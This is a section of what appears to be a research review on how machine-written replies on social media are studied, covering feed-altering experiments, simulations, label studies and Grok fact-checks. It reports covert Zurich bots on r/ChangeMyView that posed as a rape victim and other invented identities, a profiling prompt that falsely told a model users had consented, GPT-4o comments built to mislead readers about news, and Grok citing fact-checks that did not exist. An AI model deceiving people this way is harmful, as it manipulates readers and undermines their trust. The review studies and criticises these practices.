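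Mock networks let researchers observe real conversation, but participants influence one another, so each group counts as roughly one observation. Møller and colleagues' experiment therefore had only 136 groups to compare. Everyone in a group also has to be online at the same time, and one person leaving can spoil the session for the rest.

### Altering a consenting user's feed

A browser extension is a small program that can change a web page before the user sees it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used one to alter the X feeds of consenting Americans during the 2024 election campaign, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They tested whether posts hostile to political opponents or to democratic norms make people colder towards the other party.

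Participants installed the extension and used X in their desktop browser for ten days. Whenever X sent a batch of about 35 posts to someone's "For You" feed, the extension intercepted it and passed it to the team's server. A classifier picked out the political posts, and GPT-3.5 checked each one for eight features, such as support for political violence. The team counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. The server then rearranged the batch and returned it. This process added about three seconds when the feed first opened.

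The team left all feeds unchanged for the first three days to get a baseline. For the next seven days, one experiment moved hostile posts far down the feeds of about half its participants. A parallel experiment added hostile posts to the feeds of about half its own participants, using real posts that X had recently recommended to others with the same politics. The control groups' feeds also went through the server but came back in their original order, so the delay couldn't explain any difference between groups.

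Participants rated the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.11 points warmer than their control group did, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more rated it 2.48 points colder than theirs did, with an interval of 0.17 to 4.79. Either effect could be tiny, but ratings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as the team had expected, so chance is a less likely explanation.

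The team also placed short questions in the feed. The answers showed changes of roughly 4 to 5 points in anger and sadness, again on a scale of 0 to 100, which the survey after the experiment did not detect. A study of replies should therefore also ask people soon after they read a thread, or it may miss brief effects.

Only 1,256 (22%) of the 5,626 people who started the screening task finished the study. Many of the others dropped out early because they were on a phone or an unsupported browser. Participants received $0.50 for screening and $20 for finishing, for a total of about $26,000, not counting recruitment fees, computing or programmers' time.

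To study replies, researchers could have the extension intercept the data that loads a thread. In the simpler version, the server removes replies it judges to be synthetic before the thread appears. A comparison group should lose the same number of human-written replies from similar positions, because a shorter thread might itself change how readers react. The detector's mistakes would make the measured effect smaller here too, so it makes sense to start with replies from disclosed accounts such as Grok.

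Inserting replies gives researchers control over the text. They could prepare matched replies to posts that X is recommending to participants, then show each participant either no extra reply, a human-written one, or a machine-written one with or without a label. The extension should put the reply in the same position each time and adjust the visible comment count. It must also intercept any answer a participant writes to an inserted reply, because that reply doesn't exist on X and a public answer to it would confuse others in the thread.

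Participants may open too few threads for this to work well. The median participant in the study by Piccardi and colleagues viewed 94 posts a day, or about 660 over seven days. Someone who opened the thread under one post in fifty (an invented figure) would read about 13 threads in that time. Researchers could get replies read more often by placing them directly in the feed, where X already shows some conversations, but they would then be measuring the effect of unusually prominent replies.

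Condom-Tibau and colleagues rate control in browser-extension studies as low because an extension can't change how the platform ranks or distributes posts. These studies can't answer most questions about spread, because an inserted reply exists only in one participant's browser, where nobody else can answer it and it can't affect X's ranking. This isolation mostly helps studies of credibility, because one participant's treatment rarely reaches another.

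### Building on an open network

Bluesky, a network that resembles X, runs on public technical rules called the AT Protocol. Outsiders can build a client (the app people use to read and post), a feed generator (a service that chooses and orders posts) or a labeler (a service that attaches labels to posts and accounts). These all work with the same accounts and posts, so participants can switch to a researcher's app without losing their followers.

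Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe how a team could test misinformation warnings on Bluesky. The team's labeler would read Bluesky's public stream of posts and flag misinformation. Participants would install a modified copy of the official app, which would show or hide the flags depending on each participant's assigned group. The app would also record which posts appeared on screen and for how long, while Bluesky's public data would show likes, reposts and replies.

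The same design works for comparing labelled and unlabelled synthetic replies. A labeler could mark replies from known AI accounts, and the app could show the mark to half the participants. A modified app could also hide, insert or reorder replies, and could run on phones. A custom feed alone wouldn't be enough because it selects posts but doesn't change the threads beneath them.

To protect people outside the study, the app in this plan would only simulate reposts of misinformation and would hide participants' new posts from outsiders. But a study of spread needs real reposts, and participants may behave differently if they notice that nobody outside the study replies to them.

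The plan describes an experiment that has not been completed. A team would have to rebrand the app, replace the parts that report data to Bluesky, and keep its own servers running throughout. If the team recruited people who had never used Bluesky, the study would lose some of the realism that justified the effort.

### Simulated users

In a simulation, language models take the place of participants, so researchers can try treatments that would be harmful or impractical with people. Each model gets a profile, sees posts and chooses an action.

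Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, tested whether simulated users behave as research on people would predict. They built 558 of them from the profiles and follower links of real Weibo accounts and ran them all on Qwen-8B, a small Chinese model. During a simulated day, these users saw 50 real posts and one another's reposts, and could read, like, repost or quote them.

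The team varied how many posts a user saw at once, from about 7 to 33. It also varied whether the prompt described liking as the usual response, described reposting as usual, or gave no information about what others do. As theories of limited attention predict, users were less likely to respond to a post when they saw more posts at once. In the baseline condition, the odds of a response were 73% lower with 33 posts than with 7. Users also responded more to posts that were already popular and shifted towards whichever response the prompt described as usual.

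A short passage in the prompt describing reposting as usual raised its share of all responses from under 2% to between 62% and 83%. Such a passage can therefore largely determine how far posts travel in a simulation. Leaving it out doesn't make the prompt neutral, because the model then defaulted to liking posts and almost never reposted them. The team also didn't randomise popularity, so popular posts may have drawn more responses partly because the model was more likely to respond to them anyway.

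A simulation that reproduces known patterns may still estimate a new effect badly. Suppose two simulations both reproduce the effects of crowding and popularity, but one predicts that a synthetic reply cuts reposts by 2% and the other predicts 20%. We can't use the known patterns to choose between them. It is also easier to get the direction of an effect right than its size, and Peng and colleagues cite replication work suggesting that simulations with language models can exaggerate effects. A model may even have learned the known patterns from research papers in its training data, which wouldn't help it estimate an effect that nobody has measured.

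Readers often mistook Bouleimen and colleagues' model-written threads for real ones. This shows that models can write like Reddit users, but not that their stated opinions change as users' opinions do. In a simulation of synthetic replies, models would also be responding to model-written text, which may change their stated opinions more or less than it would change people's opinions.

A stronger test would have a simulation predict the effect sizes of several new experiments on replies before researchers run them with people. Peng and colleagues' study can't replace this test because it left out comments. For now, simulations are useful for debugging a study and finding treatments that may interact, but not for estimating how much a reply changes belief or spread.

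### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Posting replies on a live platform avoids most of this artificiality, and it doesn't require deceiving people about who is speaking. Donati and Song's Facebook experiment used comments that real users had written. The University of Zurich researchers instead ran covert bots on r/ChangeMyView, where the original poster can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view.

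The researchers reported in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), that they had commented on 1,061 posts, randomly assigning each post one of three kinds of machine reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalised ones, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For the third kind, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on comments that had earned deltas, so that its replies would match the forum's style.

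In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed some of the identities the bots had claimed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt used to profile users, in which the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

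Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and forum-style replies 9%. The researchers compared these figures with a rate of 3% for human comments and concluded that the machine replies were three to six times as persuasive.

That comparison is weak because the researchers randomised only the kind of machine reply. Human users chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, while each machine reply had been chosen over fifteen other drafts. The bots could also invent personal experiences, which an honest commenter can't do. The result did hold after the researchers accounted for how quickly the bots replied. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* adds that the study had no controls for trolls or for other bots, some of which may have been counted as human.

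Another problem is that more than half of the 1,061 posts were later deleted, and the researchers discarded them, leaving 478. If the three arms were about equal in size, roughly 70 of the remaining replies (15%) earned a delta. Counting every discarded post as a failure would lower this to under 7%, although the human rate might also fall if deleted posts were included. If some kinds of reply made deletion more likely, the remaining posts in the three arms may no longer be comparable.

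The study gives no sign that profiling users made replies more persuasive. The confidence intervals for personalised replies (13 to 25%) and generic replies (12 to 23%) overlap almost entirely, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Forum-style replies did clearly worse than generic ones, but the difference may be due to the model rather than the style, because GPT-4o wrote all the forum-style replies and a mix of three models wrote the others.

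The researchers also reported that no user had suggested that a machine wrote the comments, but this doesn't show that nobody suspected it. The forum's Rule 3 seems to discourage such accusations, since the moderators had to explain that people could discuss the fake accounts under their announcement without breaking the rule. Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for violating its terms of service.

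The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators filed an ethics complaint in response and informed the forum's users on 26 April. The moderators said they would have refused permission, and that the researchers had switched from the "values-based" arguments in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but it considered the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

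Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university then told 404 Media that its ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data.

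### Consent, debriefing and bystanders

The Zurich researchers argued that disclosure would have made their study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Their argument has some merit, because people may argue differently when they know they are talking to a machine, and paid volunteers know that someone is watching them. People who run covert bots don't ask for consent, so a study limited to willing participants could misjudge how well those bots work.

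Researchers can keep the details of a study from participants without hiding the study itself. Piccardi and colleagues told participants only the essentials about their study's purpose, and 74% later reported that they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. Participants can likewise consent to a study that may add or hide replies without being told which ones it changed.

Researchers can also ask moderators before starting a study. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), an r/ChangeMyView moderator said they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand. The CMV Mod Team pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its users. The covert experiment was realistic, but it had no randomised human arm, so it could not show that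 machines were more persuasive than people.

Some questions remain out of reach, such as how months of undisclosed bot activity would affect a forum whose members would never volunteer for a study. Researchers could ask such a community to approve in advance a period when machines may write some replies. If it refuses, they can still observe bots that others have released, as Yang and Menczer did with fox8, but they will learn less about cause and effect.

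Observational studies also raise ethical problems, even when every post is public. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies examined mentioned an ethics board or a related term. Profiling users is more intrusive than counting their comments. The Zurich researchers inferred users' ethnicity and political views, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive.

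Researchers running an experiment on replies should tell participants in the consent form that the software may add, remove or reorder replies, and that a machine may have written some of them. The form should also cover what the software records and how to withdraw. It doesn't have to include the hypothesis or the participant's arm. If the researchers later change the treatment, they should take the new version back to the ethics committee before using it.

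Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the study did and correcting anything false it led them to believe. Here, that means showing them which replies the researchers inserted and which claims in those replies were untrue. The debriefing should go to everyone who enrolled, which is better than putting it on the last page of the final survey, where people who drop out won't see it. Many people may drop out. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, 31% of the participants enrolled through one recruitment company did not finish.

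Consent forms and debriefings don't protect bystanders. A public reply affects the post's author, the other people in the thread and anyone who finds it later, and researchers can't trace all these readers to correct a false claim. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research argued that the Zurich experiment also wronged the marginalised groups that the bots impersonated. Cornell researcher Sara Gilbert, quoted in Retraction Watch, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if its users no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

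The safest approach is to show inserted replies only to people who have consented, and to stop participants from reposting false material. If a study needs public replies, the researchers should get the moderators' agreement, avoid giving the bots invented life stories, and afterwards mark or remove every reply the bots posted.

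## Measuring credibility when machine-written comments dispute the news

Comments can change how people treat news whether or not a machine wrote them. Lu, Lim and Yin (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, cite a 2019 experiment by Jonas Colliander on false news. People who saw critical comments were less inclined to share the story or comment on it favourably than people who saw supportive ones. The influence of the critical comments was useful in this case because they were right.

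A comment that disputes a news story may give readers a reason to doubt it, such as a date that doesn't fit, and also shows them that somebody doubts it. A reader who skips the argument may still notice that three people in a row think the story is fake. A language model can write plausible reasons, and an operator with several accounts can make the doubt appear to come from several people. But readers may ignore commenters who contradict their politics, so it was not obvious in advance how much such comments would matter.

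### An experiment with misleading bots

Lu and colleagues recruited 176 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. On a forum built for the study, participants read political news stories, each with a headline, a picture and some comments. They judged whether each story was real or fake and rated how likely they were to share it, from 1 to 7. The stories came from a pool of 30, of which 17 were real. The team chose stories that were hard to judge. In a pilot, people working alone judged most of them correctly only 50 to 70% of the time.

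The team randomly assigned each participant to one of three arms. In the control arm, each story had three comments by people from the pilot. The second arm added three comments by GPT-4o, and the third instead added three GPT-4o replies to the human comments. The team told the model to argue against the truth, so it called real stories fake and fake stories real. Participants thought they were reading the opinions of other participants.

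The table gives the differences from the control arm as Cohen's d, in units of standard deviation. Sharing discernment is a person's willingness to share real news minus their willingness to share fake news.

| Outcome | Bot comments | Bot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single judgement | −0.24 | −0.26 |
| Truth discernment | −0.61 | −0.73 |
| Willingness to share real news | −0.44 | −0.19 |
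| Willingness to share fake news | No change detected | No change detected |
| Sharing discernment | −0.68 | −0.52 |

The effects on discernment and accuracy describe much the same loss, although the figure for discernment is more than twice as large. A single judgement is either right or wrong, so its standard deviation is close to 0.5 when people are right about 60% of the time. A d of 0.24 to 0.26 is therefore a fall in accuracy of roughly 12 percentage points, or one extra mistake in every eight stories. With similar numbers of real and fake stories, that fall lowers discernment by about 24 points, because discernment adds together the losses in accuracy on each kind.

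The rest of the gap comes from averaging. Discernment is one score per person, based on about 11 stories, and such averages vary less than single judgements. Dividing the same loss by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger d. If participants had judged 40 stories each, their scores would have varied even less and d would have been larger, even with equally persuasive bots. Anyone comparing experiments on discernment should therefore convert the results to percentage points first.

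The discernment result is also statistically more reliable than the accuracy result. The accuracy test treats all 1,936 judgements as independent, but they came from only 176 people, and someone who is gullible about one story is probably gullible about others too.

Bots that called real news fake made people less willing to share it, but bots that called fake news real did not make people detectably more willing to share it. One possible reason is that doubt is enough to stop someone from sharing a story, whereas most people don't share most of the news they believe. The experiment also had fewer ratings of fake stories than of real ones, which made a change in willingness to share fake stories harder to detect.

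Bot comments reduced willingness to share real news more than bot replies did (d = 0.26 between the two arms), although both reduced accuracy by similar amounts. One possible reason is that three separate comments may look like three people who reached the same conclusion independently, while replies may look like an argument. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the messages in the two arms differed in content as well as position.

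Some features of the forum probably made the bots more persuasive than they would be on X. Participants had to review the comments and had reason to respect them, since they were supposedly written by people doing the same task. Participants could also earn five cents for each correct judgement if they got more than 65% right, so they may have looked to the comments for help. A stranger's reply on a social network has none of these advantages, and many readers never open the thread.

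### Whose side the story was on

Lu and colleagues also asked participants which party they favoured on a series of questions, and used the answers to measure how well each participant's politics matched each story's. They split the data at the median of this measure. Both kinds of bot message reduced accuracy and discernment when a participant's politics conflicted with a story's, but neither had a statistically significant effect when they matched.

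A regression that estimates how the bots' effect changes as the match between the reader and the story's party improves is a better test than comparing two halves of the data. Each half is small and noisy, so finding an effect in only one doesn't show that they differ. In the regression, bot replies cut the odds of a correct judgement by about 58% for someone who never sided with the story's party and about 8% for someone who always did, a difference that only just reached significance (p = 0.041). For bot comments, the reductions were about 53% and 16%, and chance could explain that difference.

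The team suggests that people accept the bots' arguments when those arguments suit their politics. This explanation works for real stories. If a true report embarrasses a Republican reader's party, that reader would welcome a bot's claim that it is fake. But the bots called fake stories real, so the same reader would not welcome a bot's comment on a false report that embarrassed the party. If the explanation is right, the bots should do the most harm on real stories that conflict with a reader's politics and much less on conflicting fake ones. Splitting the conflicting stories into real and fake would test this, though each group would contain few judgements.

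People with higher scores on the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether someone stops to check a tempting wrong answer, were more accurate in every arm of the experiment. But the bots affected them about as much as they affected everyone else.

### Stance and truth

Whether machine-written comments lower discernment depends on which stories they support and which they attack, not just on how persuasive they are. Lu and colleagues chose the combination that lowers discernment most. The invented example below shows how much this choice matters. In it, a set of comments always shifts the share of readers who call a story real by 12 points in the direction the comments argue.

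| What the added comments do | True stories called real | False stories called real | Truth discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added comments | 65% | 40% | 25 |
| Attack true stories, support false ones | 53% | 52% | 1 |
| Attack every story | 53% | 28% | 25 |
| Support every story | 77% | 52% | 25 |
| Support true stories, attack false ones | 77% | 28% | 49 |

The comments are equally persuasive in all four arms that include them, but discernment ranges from 1 to 49. A study that measured only discernment would miss a campaign that called every story from a newspaper fake, even though the campaign would lower belief in the newspaper's true stories by 12 points.

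A study should therefore report belief in true stories, belief in false stories, and the difference between them. It should also assign the stance of the comments independently of truth, so that some stories of each kind get supportive comments and others get hostile ones. Researchers can then work out the result for any kind of campaign from the same data. Lu and colleagues measured the harm done by an operator who knows which stories are true and wants readers to misjudge them. Such operators exist, but a bot that attacks one party's news regardless of truth is probably easier to run, because nobody has to check the facts.

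### Isolating machine authorship

The treated threads differed from the control threads in more than authorship, so the experiment does not establish that machines are dangerously persuasive. Treated threads had six messages instead of three, which gave readers more to read and made it seem that more people were taking part. The additional messages also all argued for the wrong answer. If two of the three original commenters were right about a story, the correct answer had a two-to-one majority in the control thread but was outnumbered four to two in the treated thread.

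The experiment had no arm in which people wrote the misleading messages. Three people given the same instructions as GPT-4o might have done as much damage, or more. Even an equal number of ordinary human comments would not have made the comparison fair, because the pilot participants wrote whatever they thought, while GPT-4o was told to mislead.

A design with five arms would separate these influences. Every thread begins with the same three human comments, and the arms differ only in what comes after them:

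| Arm | What the thread adds |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing |
| B | Three more spontaneous comments from the pilot |
| C | Three comments by people paid to argue against the truth |
| D | Three comments by a model with the same instructions |
| E | The comments from arm D, labelled as AI |

Lu and colleagues compared A with D. Using each letter for the average discernment in that arm, their result breaks down as follows:

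D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C)

B − A is the effect of more comments with the usual mixture of opinions. C − B is the effect of making those comments misleading, D − C is the effect of having a machine write them, and E − D is the effect of the label. For bot replies, the human-written and machine-written messages would have to answer the same comments in the same positions.

Arm C is the most expensive because it needs several writers and several comments for each story. Comparing one person's text with one model's text might only show that this person writes badly. The writers also have to work without a chatbot, which is hard to guarantee when they work from home. As in any comparison of authorship, whether to match the texts in arms C and D for length and tone depends on the research question.

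Some evidence from news headlines suggests that D − C would be small. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and Sharing Intentions of Human- and AI-Generated Fake News*, surveyed people in 27 European countries. Each participant judged eight headlines about the war between Russia and Ukraine, four written by people and four by GPT-4, with equal numbers of real and fake headlines. Participants believed the fake headlines less than the real ones, whoever had written them, and belief differed only minimally between human-written and machine-written headlines. A headline leaves little room to argue, so a model might still have an advantage in comments, where it can answer a particular objection.

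Even if D − C is close to zero, machines could still worsen the problem by adding more comments. An experiment with three bot messages per story can't show how the harm grows when there are thirty.

### What the labels were attached to

Arm E matters because platforms and lawmakers often propose labels as a remedy, but most experiments on labels have tested them on posts, articles or free-standing messages rather than replies. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on short arguments about public policy. *Equally Credible?* (Ptaszek and Metzger, 2026) tested them on news articles and social media posts, and *Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) on health posts in the style of Weibo. *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in testing labels on bot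 replies; it also tested them on news posts with AI-generated pictures.

| Study | What carried the AI label | Compared with | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy arguments | A human-expert label, and no label | No detected change in persuasion, perceived accuracy or sharing |
| Ptaszek and Metzger | Articles and posts | A human label | Mostly none, but slightly lower credibility for posts |
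| Lin and Zhang | Health posts | No label | Lower credibility for accurate posts, higher for false ones |
| Chen and colleagues | Bot replies | No label | More trust in the bot with a simple label, slightly less with a detailed one |
| Chen and colleagues | News posts with AI pictures | No label | Less trust and sharing with a simple label, much less sharing with a detailed one |

A label that makes readers distrust a post lowers their belief in what it reports, but a label that makes them distrust a reply disputing the post should restore some of that belief. None of these experiments measured whether belief in the post recovers. Chen and colleagues came closest, but their bots replied to posts about personal feelings and social events, and they measured trust in the bot rather than in the post.

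Their experiment was also small, with 60 pupils at one high school in Henan split among an unlabelled arm and two labelled ones, or about 20 in each. In the labelled arms, the words "AI social bots" appeared after the account's name. In one of them, hovering over the label also opened a box saying that a large language model powered the account. The experiment suggests that labelling a reply need not make readers hostile to it, but it is too small to estimate the size of any effect.

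### Why the results on labels differ

Findings differ partly because researchers ask different questions. A reader can think less of a source and still accept what it says. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people rated the source of some advice as less competent after learning that it was an AI. Their opinion of the advice, and their willingness to use or share it, did not change. In another experiment it describes, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI than when they were labeled as coming from a human, especially a human expert. But people's ratings of how persuasive a text is may not match how much it persuades them.

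Gallegos and colleagues measured persuasion directly by asking 1,601 Americans how much they supported a policy, from 0 to 100, before and after reading one of four arguments by GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the argument, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the arguments moved people by 9.74 points. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.73 to 1.96. At the ends of that interval, the label would weaken the argument's effect by about 18% or strengthen it by about 20%, so the experiment rules out a large effect of this label on these arguments but not a modest one.

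*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 92% of participants believed the authorship label they saw, so this result can't be explained by people ignoring or disbelieving the label. The result still calls for caution because 31% of participants who saw no label also thought an AI had written the argument, while 39% thought a person had and the rest were unsure. Among those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. The label therefore changed the beliefs of about two people in three, so the comparison understates the effect of believing in AI authorship by about a third.

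Comparing an AI label with a human label gives a stronger contrast in beliefs. In the same experiment, the AI label made the arguments 1.04 points less persuasive than the human-expert label, with an interval of −2.89 to 0.80. When the team removed people who did not believe their label, the gap grew to 1.82 points and fell just short of significance (p = 0.063). But people who reject a human label may differ from those who reject an AI label, so removing both groups can make the arms less comparable. The comparison that includes everyone is therefore more trustworthy.

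The right comparison depends on the study's purpose. Platforms that label AI text usually leave human text unmarked, so the effect of such a policy is the difference between showing a label and showing none. A study of how readers feel about machines needs to compare the AI label with one that says a person wrote the text. Long and colleagues used a similar condition in an experiment with 1,500 people on public health posts, telling participants in one arm explicitly that no one had used AI.

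The wording of a label matters too. Calling an author "an expert AI model" is close to a recommendation. Lin and Zhang instead labeled posts with a line of red text above them, which began with "Attention" and stated that AI had been detected. They showed 433 people in China eight posts by GPT-4, four accurate and four misleading, and software randomly chose which ones carried the label. On a scale from 1 to 5, the label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points. For misleading posts, their coefficients appear to imply a rise of about 0.7 points, which is larger than the drop for accurate posts.

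Lin and Zhang suggest that readers think of machines as objective, which makes a false claim look more factual, and as cold, which makes a good explanation less appealing, but they did not measure either perception. A simpler possibility is that the label made readers rely less on the text. The team used a pretest to select accurate posts that scored above 3.5 and misleading ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. If a red warning distracts readers or makes them less sure of their own judgement, high ratings will fall and low ratings will rise towards the middle of the scale. Adding false posts that readers find fairly believable would help distinguish the explanations. Trust in machines should raise the ratings of those posts too, while a shift towards the middle should leave them about the same.

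The result is also based on four posts of each kind, and one of the patterns behind it varied by topic. The label helped less among people with negative attitudes to AI when the misleading posts were about food, but these attitudes made no detectable difference when the posts were about disease. Ptaszek and Metzger found that attitudes to AI did not affect credibility ratings, and that readers used similar clues to judge texts with either label.

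Attitudes to AI also vary between countries. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States, so the same AI label may reassure Chinese readers but put off American ones. Zoizner and colleagues (2025) found that people judged news attributed to AI as negatively as news from sources on the opposite political side, a much harsher reaction than Ptaszek and Metzger observed. Age may matter too. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, older people found the arguments 3.13 points less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, although this was the only clear difference among the many groups they examined.

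### Labelling a misleading comment

These results allow a rough guess about arm E. Suppose misleading bot comments reduce accuracy by 12 percentage points, as they seem to have done in Lu and colleagues' experiment, and a label weakens that effect by 18%, the largest reduction within the interval from Gallegos and colleagues' experiment. The label would then restore about 2 of the 12 points. Detecting an effect of that size would require many more than 176 participants.

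The guess could be too low, because comments can also persuade by suggesting that other people doubt a story. A policy message can persuade readers whether or not they believe its author holds the view. But three comments that call a story fake are persuasive partly because they seem to show that three people doubt it, and a label that reveals a bot removes that evidence even if the argument remains. Researchers could test this by comparing one comment with three, both with and without labels. If three unlabelled comments reduce the story's credibility far more than one does, but three labelled comments reduce it little more than one labelled comment, the label has removed the impression that several people doubt the story.

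Labels will probably also affect some readers much more than others. In *From Doubt to Action*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed people health misinformation with an AI comment that either approved of it or debunked it, and varied how popular the post seemed. When people trusted the AI and the post had little support from other users, debunking comments made them think harder about the post, which made them more willing to look for further information. Debunking had little effect on people who did not trust the AI. The researchers measured whether people intended to seek information, not whether they believed the post, and did not test human comments. Participants' trust in AI also seems to have predated the study, so those who trusted it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

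Lu and colleagues propose labelling comments that a detector identifies as machine-written. But detectors miss many short comments, and readers who see labels on some comments may conclude that people wrote the rest. An experiment on this proposal should therefore include threads in which only some of the bot comments are labelled, and test whether the unlabelled ones are more persuasive than they would be without any labels. It should also include human comments wrongly labelled as machine-written, since detectors make that mistake too.

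They also suggest a page telling readers what language models can do. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found that exposure to information about generative AI made news less believable. A test of the page should therefore include threads without bots, where any fall in belief in true stories does only harm.

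## Measuring the effect of AI fact-checks posted as replies

Machine-written replies can also help readers by correctly telling them whether a post is true. On X, users who doubt a post can reply to it and ask for a check from Grok or from @AskPerplexity, the account of the AI search company Perplexity. The bot's answer appears beneath that request, so apart from the person who asked, it mostly reaches people who open the thread and scroll that far.

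Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Bobek and colleagues classified 17.8% of their prompts as requests for verification, but they covered only Grok, over fewer months and in all languages. Some requests are jokes or taunts. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, and a language model classified 24.4% of them as rhetorical or containing no question.

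Grok took a median of 59 seconds to answer these requests, less than half the time Bobek and colleagues measured a year earlier. X has since begun letting only paying subscribers get answers from Grok when demand is high, so the people who get fact-checks may now differ from those in either study.

### How accurate the answers are

Renault and colleagues compared the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. The fact-checkers' ratings matched Grok's 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

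An agreement rate of 54.5% is better than it sounds, because posts could also get ratings between true and false. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both rated. For 13.6%, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. For the remaining third, at least one bot gave an intermediate rating.

The fact-checkers' agreement with one another is the right benchmark for the bot because they make mistakes too. Suppose two fact-checkers label posts true or false, each is correct on 80% of posts, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right on 64% of posts and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. An equally accurate bot whose mistakes were also independent would agree with each of them 68% of the time, and a bot that never made a mistake would agree with each of them only 80% of the time.

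This measure still only shows how often a bot agrees with fact-checkers. If the fact-checkers all trust the same mistaken report, a bot that gets the answer right will score lower. A bot can also score higher by repeating what fact-checkers have published. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok's replies mentioned the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh 560 times during the war in Iran. Testing a bot on posts that no one has yet checked would show how well it works without published fact-checks to repeat.

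With a sample of 100 posts, an agreement rate of 54.5% has a 95% confidence interval of about 45 to 64%, if each post counts as one yes-or-no result. The team could still conclude that Grok did worse than the fact-checkers because everyone rated the same posts. A confusing post lowers all the agreement rates together, so the gap between them varies less than the rates do. But 100 posts are too few to measure particular kinds of error precisely. If 50 of the posts were true and a bot called 10 of those false, its error rate on true posts would be 20%, with an interval of about 11 to 33%.

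Wack and Warren describe a later version of the paper that used 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4, but more than half of the change came from lower agreement among the fact-checkers. The smaller gap is therefore only weak evidence that Grok was better than it first seemed.

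The version of the model matters too. Rand wrote on Bluesky that Grok-4 agreed with the fact-checkers 64% of the time on the original 100 posts when the team queried it through its API instead of tagging it on X. Researchers who want to know what X users were told should therefore collect the public replies, because querying the model directly may give better answers.

For 2026, Wack and Warren compared Grok's verdicts with those of a Perplexity model with web search. Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These rates are much higher than the 52.6% above, partly because they exclude posts on which either model gave no clear verdict. The two models may also make the same mistakes, since they can find the same web pages.

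Accuracy is probably lower for breaking news, when people most want a quick check. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) reports that Grok confidently spread misinformation about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran, although he thinks its verdicts may be more right than wrong overall. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found Grok's answers inconsistent. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims, in which giving the models curated evidence helped a lot. However, nobody has such evidence ready in the first hours of a news event.

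Grok also makes mistakes about true posts. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* describes a video of an October 2025 protest, which Grok dated to 2017. Its reply referred to multiple supporting fact-checks, but none existed, and the Community Note it cited was only a proposal that offered no evidence. Two days later, Grok gave the right date. Anyone scoring Grok's accuracy therefore has to record when it answered, because a later answer may not repeat the original mistake.

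Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got misinformation from several chatbots about false claims even after it had published corrections. Only 30.4% of the Grok answers in Wack and Warren's data named a source or gave a link, so readers often have little to check a reply against.

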